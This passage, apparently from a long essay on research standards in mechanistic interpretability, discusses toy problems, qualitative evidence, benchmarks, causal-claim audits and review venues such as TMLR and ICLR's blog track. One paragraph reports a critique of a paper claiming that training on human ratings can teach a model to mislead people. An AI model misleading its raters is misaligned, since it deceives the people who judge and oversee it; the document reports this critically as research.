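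Casper complained that toy problems make explanation too easy. If people already know how to solve a task, they can guess what the network might be doing and check the guess. Dangerous failures in a large model are unlikely to have such obvious explanations. Casper added that authors rarely said how they had chosen their tasks, so they might have tried several and reported the one that worked. Christopher Potts, a Stanford linguist who develops interpretability methods, raised a milder version of the objection in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). He urged colleagues to analyze problems that matter instead of only toy problems that show off a method.

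A common reply to Casper is that toy problems have often led scientists to theories that later solved real problems. The dispute over how small networks combine permutations suggests a better reply. The task was simple and the researchers knew the mathematics, yet two teams published incomplete explanations. Toy problems can therefore be harder than Casper implied, and they give researchers a rare chance to learn that a convincing explanation is wrong.

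Peer review doesn't seem to have much effect on how often researchers hand-pick examples or use toy tasks. Casper criticized both web essays and conference papers for showing little practical value. Casper praised two studies as especially thorough: a Distill article on curve-detecting neurons and the ICLR paper on grokking. Distill had its own review process but was hardly a conventional venue.

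### The case for qualitative evidence

In *Zoom In*, the essay that opened Distill's Circuits thread, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues (2020) observed that interpretability researchers did not agree on what to study or how to judge the results. Some wanted benchmarks, which score methods on a fixed test, and others wanted studies of whether explanations help users. Olah and colleagues proposed borrowing a standard of rigor from natural science instead, by treating a network as something like an organism and making claims about it that experiments could prove false.

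Understanding a whole network is hard, so the researchers studied small parts. An image classifier called InceptionV1 has neurons that detect curves at particular angles. In the connections from an early curve detector to a later one for the same angle, the positive weights formed a curve, which showed that the later neuron responded to short pieces of curve along a longer one. Connections from detectors for the opposite angle were negative. Anyone who understands such a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights, so a claim to understand it can be tested and shown to be wrong.

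The essay acknowledged that this rigor had a drawback, since claims about a small circuit are much narrower than claims about the whole model. It also called the evidence for its boldest idea, that similar circuits form in different networks, "anecdotal".

*Reflections on Qualitative Research* (Olah and Jermyn, 2024) gave a fuller defense of qualitative research. It pointed out that biologists had to discover cells before they could count white blood cells. In a mature field, researchers usually know which few hypotheses are plausible and can choose a number that distinguishes them. A physicist in the 1800s trying to explain the Sun's energy could not have done this, because nobody had thought of nuclear reactions.

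They also warned that a single number hides most of the data. They cited Anscombe's quartet, four sets of points with the same averages, spread and correlation that look completely different when plotted. They accused some interpretability papers of inventing a metric and measuring it very carefully without ever establishing that it tracked the property of interest. Their own team had made a similar mistake with a new way of training SAEs. It looked promising on summary statistics, and the researchers realized these were misleading only when they inspected individual features.

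Olah and Jermyn proposed that qualitative researchers tell a discovery from an accident by looking for what they called the signal of structure, a pattern so detailed that it can't be noise or a product of the measuring instrument. Their example is Robert Hooke's drawings of cells. Even if Hooke had looked at hundreds of dull specimens and published only the best one, the cells would still have been real.

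This answers part of Casper's objection, since one sufficiently striking example can prove that a phenomenon exists, but it can't show how common the phenomenon is or whether the researcher has explained it correctly.

The criterion is also harder to apply to language models than to cells under a microscope. Olah and Jermyn noted that some saliency maps look impressive mainly because they reproduce the outlines of the original image, so they required researchers to rule out every other source of structure, including the input. Text is also highly structured. Bricken and colleagues found features for single words even in their shuffled network, so a clear feature may reflect the language more than anything the model has learned. Researchers can rule this out only with a control experiment, so qualitative work still needs the kind of baseline that NLP critics were asking for.

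### Whether mechanistic interpretability has a paradigm

Olah and Jermyn's argument depends on interpretability being pre-paradigmatic, the historian of science Thomas Kuhn's term for a field with no shared theories, methods or standards for judging new work. If mechanistic interpretability already had such standards, its researchers would have less excuse for not meeting them.

Sharkey (2025) argued in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* that mechanistic interpretability (MI) had inherited a paradigm from computational neuroscience and connectionism, the older study of artificial neural networks as models of the mind. Researchers in both traditions look for representations spread across neurons, disable parts of a network to see what changes, and record which inputs activate a neuron most. They also value similar discoveries. Neuroscientists reported a brain cell that responded to the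 actress Jennifer Aniston, and MI researchers reported an artificial neuron for Donald Trump.

One commenter on *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, who had a background in neuroscience, thought some of the post's parallels were superficial, since scientists in almost every field turn things up or down to see what changes. Adam Shai suspected that people who called MI pre-paradigmatic only meant that it had no good paradigm, and asked what difference the label made to their work. Sharkey doubted that it made much difference. Sharkey also conceded that whether MI was pre-paradigmatic was subjective, and that it could reasonably count as pre-paradigmatic if viewed as a branch of machine learning.

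Another commenter asked why the account left out most research on explainable AI. The commenter believed that Olah had coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" (MI) to distance the work from methods with known weaknesses, and that MI had then run into the same weaknesses. The commenter also thought the failure of SAE features was unsurprising and should have prompted more discussion of how the community does science. Sharkey's own history partly supports this criticism, since neuroscientists had known for years that one cell can respond to several unrelated things, yet the same discovery in artificial networks caused a crisis in early MI.

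An inherited paradigm doesn't guarantee good methods either. *Mech interp lacks good paradigms*, an earlier forum post, describes an attempt to use neuroscience techniques on a microprocessor, which engineers understand completely. Disabling its parts one by one failed to reveal how it works. The post compares this to activation patching, though patching can be more informative because researchers choose what replaces each component.

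The lack of an agreed test for a complete explanation is not a good reason to leave out a control. Hewitt and Liang, for example, did not need a settled theory of language models to test how well a probe predicts random labels.

### Benchmarks and the influence of famous researchers

Potts sympathized with Olah and Jermyn but worried about the effects of having no benchmarks. In June 2026, Potts posted a satirical rap about SAEs, with notes explaining the jokes. Potts argued in the notes that without benchmarks, ideas get attention for being fashionable, and popular groups get it whatever they do. Benchmarks, in Potts's view, at least let an outsider with an unusual idea point to a good score. Potts, a linguist, saw a warning in linguistics, where researchers have joked for decades that Noam Chomsky's Minimalist Program never becomes more than a "program".

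Potts has a stake in this argument as a co-creator of AxBench, a benchmark for steering (changing a model's behavior by altering its internal activity). On AxBench, SAEs did worse than simple baselines, and no internal method beat prompting the model. Other researchers replied with a paper reporting that SAEs could beat simple baselines. That exchange supports Potts's case for benchmarks, since both sides could argue about the same test. But Potts accepted Olah and Jermyn's worry that benchmarks can lead people to keep refining old ideas instead of trying new ones.

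The second verse makes fun of Potts's own specialty, methods that search a model's activity for directions with a particular causal role. Such a search can be powerful enough to find structure even in a random network. Potts recommends comparing the result with one from a random network, a safeguard similar to a control task, and checking whether the result carries over to new cases.

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that attention and money should follow the field's track record, which they considered dismal, and not the enthusiasm of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. They described one study in which a neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear role until researchers tried different sentences and the pattern disappeared. In another, a DeepMind team spent months finding components of the 70-billion-parameter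 model Chinchilla that seemed responsible for one task, but those components explained less of the result when the task's format changed slightly.

Hendrycks and Hiscott concluded that more than a decade of work on mechanistic interpretability had produced almost no returns. Their examples don't justify such a sweeping conclusion, because they listed only disappointments, and some of the methods they listed, such as saliency maps, are not specific to mechanistic interpretability. Potts gave examples of successes, including induction heads, which helped inspire better designs for models that process long texts. Hendrycks also promotes a rival approach, whose proponents Belinkov had accused of ignoring earlier work.

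Potts and Hendrycks both objected to deference to insiders. Potts said that negative evaluations of SAEs had little effect until influential people in the SAE community said similar things, and then opinion shifted abruptly. Hendrycks was blunter, blaming a "genius worship culture" in a forum comment, and was surprised by how many readers disagreed. The timing fits Potts's account, but the insiders also had new experimental results, so readers may have been responding to better evidence.

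Double-blind review should reduce this kind of deference, at least when reviewers don't recognize the authors, whereas forum readers see a name beside every post. But a famous laboratory can still decide what many researchers work on next, and those researchers then submit that work to conferences.

### Reviewers and papers that disprove earlier claims

Olah and Jermyn blamed a wider scientific culture, rather than reviewers in particular, in which a familiar graph with error bars looks like science even if it measures the wrong thing. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers did accuse reviewers of rewarding benchmark scores over careful description. He works outside mechanistic interpretability, studying claims that neural networks see or think as people do, and his complaint concerns general machine-learning conferences and scientific journals, not ACL.

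*On the importance of severely testing deep learning models of cognition* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) argued that many claims about deep learning models of cognition had never faced a severe test. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (Mayo, 2026) explains the idea, from the philosophy of statistics, that data support a claim only if the test could have exposed the claim as false. In one of Bowers's examples, people and networks learn to classify objects whose parts are arranged in a particular way, and both do well. When the researchers swap the positions of the parts, people change their answer but the networks don't, because they had learned to recognize the parts and not their arrangement.

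According to Bowers, reviewers and editors often refuse to publish such failures unless the authors also offer a "solution", meaning a model that behaves more like a person. In a comment under Mayo's post, Bowers said that NeurIPS had twice rejected a toolkit for running such tests and ICLR had rejected it once. One reviewer had complained that it was unclear how the results would help improve the models.

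Bowers's group also tested Centaur, a model that had outperformed existing cognitive models on 159 of 160 psychology experiments. People usually recall about seven digits in a standard memory test, but Centaur often recalled 256. *Nature*, which had published the paper on Centaur, declined to publish the critique. Its editor replied that Centaur's creators had acknowledged it was not a theory, and that nobody should expect it to match people in extreme situations. The journal *eLife* objected that the criticism rested on one result that might change with different training.

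*eLife*'s objection is reasonable against the claim that no network could ever behave like a person. It is much weaker against Bowers's narrower claim that a particular published model doesn't, because a later model's success would not show that the earlier one behaved like a person. But Bowers was quoting unfavorable reviews of Bowers's own work, and papers get rejected for several reasons at once. These cases show that some reviewers reason this way, but not how many do.

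Reviewers have accepted several papers that undermine earlier interpretability findings. ICML published Stander and colleagues' challenge to the first account of permutation networks, and in 2024 ICLR published Makelov and colleagues' warning about activation patching. Both papers also offered something constructive, an alternative explanation in one case and a diagnosis in the other, so they don't refute Bowers. ACL Rolling Review explicitly welcomes negative results. Blog-first publishing has a clear advantage here, because nobody on a forum can reject a failed experiment, as DeepMind's report on SAEs showed.

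### An audit of causal claims

Criticism of causal claims applies most evenly to both ways of publishing. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, argued that mechanistic interpretability papers report what changed in an experiment without explaining why the change reveals the model's mechanism. An identification assumption is a condition that must hold for the change to reveal the mechanism.

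If patching one part of a model restores the right answer, that part can affect the answer. To conclude that the model normally works this way, a researcher must assume that the patch did not activate a pathway that is usually inactive. Makelov and colleagues showed that this assumption can fail. They patched a small set of directions in a model's activity and got the expected change in behavior. But activating a different direction within the set could produce the same change, so they couldn't attribute it to the feature they thought they had found. Potts and colleagues replied that the structure was real. Potts now thinks the remaining disagreement is about whether a pathway matters if no ordinary input can activate it.

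Anyone who treats SAE features as the model's basic units must also assume that another SAE would find roughly the same ones. Lin and Liu cite Leask and colleagues, who found that about a third of the features in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data.

Lin and Liu first audited ten papers; one person searched the main texts and assigned the grades. None of the papers had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some of them. Five treated a measure such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without stating the assumptions this required, and three did so in part. Only two clearly distinguished the measurements from the assumptions, and both were mainly about the weaknesses of existing methods.

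Lin and Liu then had two people grade 30 papers from their titles, abstracts and basic publication details. Again, neither grader found a dedicated section on assumptions, but this is weak evidence because an abstract rarely reveals which sections a paper contains. The graders also agreed only 57% of the time on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Depending on how Lin and Liu settled the disagreements, 19 to 26 of the papers used a measurement in place of assumptions.

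Lin and Liu argue that the disagreement supports their case, since papers with clearly stated assumptions would be easier to grade. They may be partly right, but vague grading rules would also produce disagreement. They also get some facts wrong. They write that Wang and colleagues patched ten attention heads, although the circuit has 26, and that Bricken and colleagues studied GPT-2, although that team trained its own one-layer model.

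Lin and Liu are also somewhat unfair to Wang and colleagues, whom they fault for not stating their assumption that the circuit included every relevant pathway. Wang and colleagues did not call this an assumption, but they tested it with their completeness criterion and reported that the circuit failed the hardest version of the test. That experiment was more informative than a numbered list of assumptions would have been.

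Lin and Liu's grades for the first ten papers allow a rough comparison of venues, although Lin and Liu did not make one themselves. Eight of the papers appeared at conferences or workshops, and two were Anthropic web papers.

| Grade | Conferences and workshops (8) | Anthropic web papers (2) |
|---|---|---|
| Section on identification assumptions | 0 | 0 |
| Partial discussion of assumptions | 6 | 0 |
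| Partial check of what happens if assumptions fail | 3 | 0 |
| Measurement fully stands in for assumptions | 3 | 2 |
| Measurement partly stands in for assumptions | 3 | 0 |
| Measurement and assumptions clearly separate | 2 | 0 |

The peer-reviewed papers look better, but Lin and Liu chose the ten papers by hand, and the peer-reviewed group includes both papers about faulty methods. The two web papers came from one company and used the same technique. Conmy and colleagues' paper on automated circuit discovery, a NeurIPS spotlight, got the same grades as the web papers.

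Lin and Liu want authors to list their assumptions, test at least one, and explain how their conclusions would change if it were false. They ask conferences to add this to their submission checklists, though they recognize that authors might respond with boilerplate. ACL Rolling Review has seen authors answer "yes" to every question, which suggests that many would. Only one of the ten audited papers came from an ACL venue, a BlackboxNLP study of single neurons. Interpretability specialists had reviewed and accepted it, but the auditor found no explicit statement of its assumptions.

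## Attempts to combine open discussion with formal review

Several groups have tried to add expert review to web publishing while keeping it open. They already run a journal that reviews papers in public, a conference track for blog posts, shared benchmarks, and organized attempts to replicate published work. A conference track for refutations and a website for continuous reviewing have only been proposed. ACL runs none of these, although it published one of the two proposals.

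### A journal that asks whether the claims are supported

*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) opened in March 2022 and takes submissions all year except during a holiday pause. Under TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies*, the journal should accept a paper if accurate, convincing and clear evidence supports its claims and at least some of the journal's readers would want to know its findings. The contribution can be modest. An accurate account of one circuit in one small model could therefore be accepted, even though a conference reviewer might call it unexciting.

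Authors submit anonymously through OpenReview. An action editor, whose job is much like an area chair's, recruits at least three reviewers, and the paper then becomes public. Anyone can volunteer to review it, though the editor may decline the offer. To keep the reviews independent, the journal hides each one from the other reviewers and the public until all are in. Most rejected papers stay online with their reviews.

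TMLR's editors may retract a paper because of an honest error, and authors must list significant later changes in a section at the end of the paper. Anthropic corrected its advice on ghost grads in a similar way, but its own research team decided whether a correction was necessary.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a survey by many leading mechanistic interpretability (MI) researchers, went through this process. It reviews the field's progress and open questions. According to the LessWrong announcement of January 29, 2025, about 30 researchers from 18 organizations took part. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, combined their views on behalf of the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences. TMLR published the survey in September and gave it a certification for exceptionally thorough or insightful surveys.

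Forum readers therefore had the survey more than seven months before the journal published it, and the authors still got a peer-reviewed publication. But double-blind review can't have done much to hide the authors' identities, because many specialists must have seen the announcement, even though TMLR tells reviewers not to search for preprints. TMLR's conflict-of-interest rules also exclude close colleagues and recent collaborators, who would have included many of the best-qualified reviewers.

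The announcement said that the survey did not necessarily reflect the views of any individual author, although TMLR requires every author to take full responsibility for a paper's content. An author can vouch for a fair synthesis without agreeing with all of it, but readers can't tell who holds a particular opinion. A survey is also easy to assess for a journal that checks whether evidence supports claims, since it makes few new experimental claims.

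TMLR is not especially fast. *2024 TMLR Annual Report* (Cho, Kamath and colleagues, 2024) gives a median of 97 days from submission to decision for papers of conference length, compared with 126 at NeurIPS. ACL took 89 days in 2026. The editors blamed the delays partly on a shortage of responsive reviewers. *How Long Do TMLR Decisions Actually Take?* (Robertson, 2026), an audit of 4,865 decisions, found that 82.5% came after the journal's deadline of five weeks from the third review. The rejection rate was about 28% whether authors waited three weeks or ten.

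TMLR has also removed two older obstacles. In November 2025 it introduced a web format with interactive figures, which Distill had been created to provide. In January 2025 the Scopus database agreed to index the journal, which helps researchers whose universities count only indexed articles toward promotion.

### How the author quotas work

TMLR now limits how much each person can submit in a calendar year, after single-author submissions increased thirteenfold in one year. Shah (2026), one of the journal's editors-in-chief, sets out the rule in *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?*

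Each author starts the year with a budget of 2, or 4 if the author also reviews or edits for the journal. At TMLR's settings, a paper with *a* authors costs each of them

f(a) = 1 / (1 + 1/2ᵖ + 1/3ᵖ + … + 1/aᵖ).

The number p controls how quickly a paper counts for less toward each person's submission limit as authors are added. TMLR wanted a person to be able to submit either two solo papers or nine papers with nine authors each, so a nine-author paper must count as 2/9 of a solo paper, which makes p about 0.54. That value determines the other rows of the table.

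| Authors on each paper | Cost to each author | Papers a year | Papers a year for reviewers and editors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 6 | 12 |
| 9 | 0.22 | 9 | 18 |
| 29 | 0.11 | 17 | 34 |

Under a simpler rule, every paper would count in full toward each author's limit. Shah objects that a senior researcher with many projects would soon reach the limit and block junior co-authors. Dividing each paper's count equally among its authors would instead encourage people to add fake co-authors. Shah looked for a compromise using a model of credit in which the lead author's share of a paper is 1/(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/a). If p is 1, the amount counted toward each author's limit falls exactly as fast as this share, so a lead author gains nothing by adding names.

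TMLR's p is well below 1, and Shah acknowledges that adding fake co-authors can benefit a lead author at such settings. A lead author gets 2 units of credit for two solo papers, but 3.2 units for nine papers with eight fake co-authors each, at 0.35 per paper. The fake co-authors would have to use their own budgets and take responsibility for the papers, which should discourage some people. The quota also doesn't improve the remaining papers.

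TMLR's annual submission limit is hard on people who work alone, as many newcomers to interpretability do. TMLR counts every submission toward the limit, including those the editors reject without review, and treats a revised version of a rejected paper as a new submission. A solo author who resubmits one rejected paper has apparently reached the limit for the year.

### Reviewed blog posts at ICLR

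ICLR has run a track for blog posts since 2022. The track's organizers argue that competitive reviewing encourages authors to oversell their results, and that researchers get too little recognition for blogging. They invite posts that explain or criticize earlier research, or describe ideas that did not work. They want to avoid the polish of Distill's articles, so every post uses the same simple template.

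The procedure resembles Distill's review on GitHub. According to ICLR's *A more open process*, authors add an anonymous version of the post to a shared repository, and software turns it into a web page. Reviewers read that page and write their reviews on OpenReview. ICLR asks them not to look at the files' history, which might reveal the authors. The track accepted 48 of 96 submissions in 2025, according to ICLR's *Announcing Accepted Blogposts*. Accepted authors can also present a poster at the conference.

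One of those posts criticized *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025), a prominent interpretability paper that ICLR selected for a talk. The paper examined how models arrange concepts such as animals and kinds of animals. It reported that the directions representing levels of a hierarchy are perpendicular and that categories form geometric shapes called polytopes. In the post, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues replied that these patterns appear almost everywhere in high-dimensional spaces, even where, under the theory, they should not.

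The objection rests on the fact that, in a space with n dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically about 1/√n. With 2,000 dimensions that is 0.02, so nearly all random pairs are within three degrees of a right angle. Finding perpendicular directions is therefore weak evidence that a model has organized its concepts, unless random directions give a clearly different result.

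Golechha and colleagues had already posted the criticism on LessWrong in December 2024, so they got both quick publication and formal review from ICLR. The ICLR track alone would have been slow. For the 2026 edition, submissions were due by December 7, 2025, authors got decisions 76 days later, and the finished posts are dated April 27, 141 days after the deadline.

Reviewed posts can also include detailed checks of code. In a post that ICLR (2026) accepted, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll re-examined an ICLR 2025 paper that claimed training a model on human ratings can teach it to mislead people. They found major bugs in the paper's code, fixed them for one experiment, and found no evidence for the claim. They did not repeat the other experiments, so their results cast doubt on the claim without disproving it.

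ICLR's blog post track is a poor substitute for Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread. ICLR forbids authors from using a post to promote their own or their laboratory's earlier publications, and the Thread's essays usually build on the team's own work.

### Shared tests and organized replication

Yonatan Belinkov, who complained about missing comparisons, helped build a benchmark that can provide them. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at ICML, tests mechanistic interpretability methods on four tasks: choosing the indirect object, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. Researchers submit their results to two public leaderboards. The final scores come from test examples that entrants can't see, which makes it harder to tune a method to the test.

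One leaderboard ranks methods for finding circuits. For each circuit C, Mueller and colleagues calculate

f(C) = (m(C) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing)),

where m is a logit difference and "nothing" means the model with every component disabled. A score of 0 means that the circuit recovers none of the behavior, and 1 means that it matches the model. Methods must supply circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, so authors can't choose only the size that flatters their method.

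Mueller and colleagues then calculate two overall scores because researchers had been using "faithfulness" for two different goals. Suppose a circuit leaves out some heads that lower the right answer's score, and f is 1.2. The first score is higher for better performance, so 1.2 is better than 1. The second measures distance from the real model, so 1.2 is an error of 0.2. The simpler indirect-object circuit, which left out such heads, raised the same issue.

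The second leaderboard ranks methods for finding a particular variable inside the model, such as whether to carry the one in an addition. A method that trains on labeled examples did best, and sparse autoencoder (SAE) features did no better than the model's ordinary dimensions. These results came out in April 2025, a few weeks after DeepMind's team reported its disappointing results with SAEs.

MIB compares methods, so it can't be used to confirm that a particular explanation of a circuit is correct. Mueller and colleagues describe any benchmark as a claim about what matters to a field, and acknowledge that no choice of m is perfect. They also warn that studying the same tasks repeatedly can lead researchers to improve on those tasks alone. They included multiple-choice and science questions partly because interpretability researchers had rarely studied them. GPT-2 small, in which researchers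 have mapped many circuits, scored 92% on identifying indirect objects but below 10% on every other task.

Checking particular findings requires someone to repeat them. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which grew out of an exercise at ICLR 2018, now holds its own conference and works with the journal TMLR. TMLR gave 22 papers a reproducibility certification in 2024, up from 8 in 2023. It expects such papers to add something, such as new comparisons, and rejects those that only repeat an idea someone has already reproduced.

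Second Look Research focuses on AI safety and mechanistic interpretability. Lan and colleagues describe it as an effort to produce open-source replications in one place, but report no results from it. Its value will depend heavily on how it chooses studies. If it tried to replicate 50 randomly chosen findings and 10 failed, the failure rate among all the findings it sampled from would probably be between 11% and 33%.

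### A conference track for refutations

Researchers who find a serious error often have nowhere suitable to publish it. In *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out that the big conferences have no editorial board that can retract a paper and no standard way to attach a correction. ICLR allows public comments, but few people see them. Even a reviewed reply can go unnoticed. Preetum Nakkiran's criticism in Distill's 2019 discussion of adversarial examples has 2% as many citations as the paper it criticized.

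The proposed track at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR would review refutations and link each one to the paper it disputes. It would also accept criticism of reproducible but misleading results. Reviewers would ask whether a submission is rigorous and constructive, and whether it addresses something central to the original work. The original authors would have a special role in the review because they know the experiments best, though they also have the most to lose.

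Schaeffer and colleagues concede that conferences already publish some refutations. They argue that reviewers are often indifferent to the paper being criticized and sometimes have ties to it. TMLR has not fully solved this problem, since one researcher who submitted a critical paper there still had to push back hard against indifferent reviewers. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that much of their evidence is anecdotal, and several of their examples are refutations they wrote themselves.

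Refutations can be wrong too. In one of their cases, critics announced that a defense against adversarial examples did not work, then found errors in their own experiments and revised the claim. The track would also favor refutations of influential papers, which is a sensible use of reviewers' time but would probably leave mistakes in little-noticed papers uncorrected.

### Continuous reviewing

Lan and colleagues propose a permanent site for what they call meta-results, such as replications, failed experiments, small extensions and comments on a single graph. They describe it as an extension of LessWrong, and their examples include Variengien's re-test of the indirect-object circuit, which appeared in a comment. ACL published the proposal in its main 2026 proceedings, so it went through peer review, which most interpretability research on LessWrong had not. Publication doesn't commit ACL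 to running the site.

The proposed site would store experiments and their code in repositories, where other people could continue abandoned work. Users would draw general lessons from these experiments and propose them as guidelines. Each guideline would have its own page, where people could argue for or against it and link to relevant results. Professional auditors could later adopt the guidelines that survived this debate.

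Lan and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary study of a medical model that flags possible heart attacks. The researchers use activation patching to find the responsible components, and an auditor replicates their result. But the researchers measured only the probability of the answer "urgent". When the auditor instead measures the logit difference between "urgent" and "not urgent", several of the components no longer seem to matter.

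For example, suppose the model gives "urgent" a score of 2, "not urgent" a score of 1, and an irrelevant word a score of 3. The probability of "urgent" is then 24%. If patching lowers the irrelevant word's score to 0, that probability rises to 67%, but the difference between the two medical answers' scores is still 1, so the component suppressed the irrelevant word without affecting the diagnosis.

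The most original part of the proposal is a system for tracking what each claim depends on. Users would link a claim to specific experiments, graphs and assumptions, each with its own supporting links. If someone showed that an assumption was false, the site would mark the dependent claims as doubtful and alert users following those claims. In the dispute over how networks combine permutations, for example, the site could have marked the first team's explanation as doubtful without marking its measurements.

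Software could also estimate how likely each claim is to be true, but these estimates might look more objective than they are, because users would often be guessing at the inputs. If a claim depends on five independent assumptions, the probability that all five hold is 59% (0.9⁵) when each is 90% likely, but only 33% when each is 80% likely. Lan and colleagues accept that the scores should only be suggestions.

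### Who would do the checking

The site has no users yet, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that it depends on attracting them. Checking small parts of other people's papers takes time and brings little prestige. TMLR already struggles to find responsive reviewers, even though reviewing for a journal is a recognized academic duty. Lan and colleagues suggest that AI agents could rerun code and trace long chains of claims while people check the output. Agents can now do much of this work, but they could also fill the site with plausible comments. The interpretability workshop's organizers found the same problem with submissions and reviews.

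To reward contributors, the site would record who provided each replication, correction or failed experiment, and reviewers could build public portfolios, as programmers already do with their GitHub profiles. But a portfolio helps a researcher's career only if employers and universities value it, and they have been slow to recognize even well-known blog posts. Public credit also conflicts with anonymity. A doctoral student may not want to sign a harsh criticism of a laboratory where they hope to work. Lan and colleagues would let such a reviewer stay anonymous and perhaps claim the review later, when it is safe to do so.

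To filter out bad comments, the site would offer views showing only comments from verified experts, chosen by reputation and references much as conferences choose reviewers. These experts would have less control than the Alignment Forum's members do, because readers could switch to other views, but a newcomer's correct objection might still go unread.

Guidelines can also create false confidence, because a study that passes every listed test may have a flaw nobody thought to list. Lan and colleagues warn of this and want the guidelines to be minimal and open to revision. In their own example, the auditor rejects the medical study for using probabilities instead of logit differences. The indirect-object paper used logit differences and would have passed that check, but its ICLR reviewer found that the paper had misstated what a logit difference can explain.
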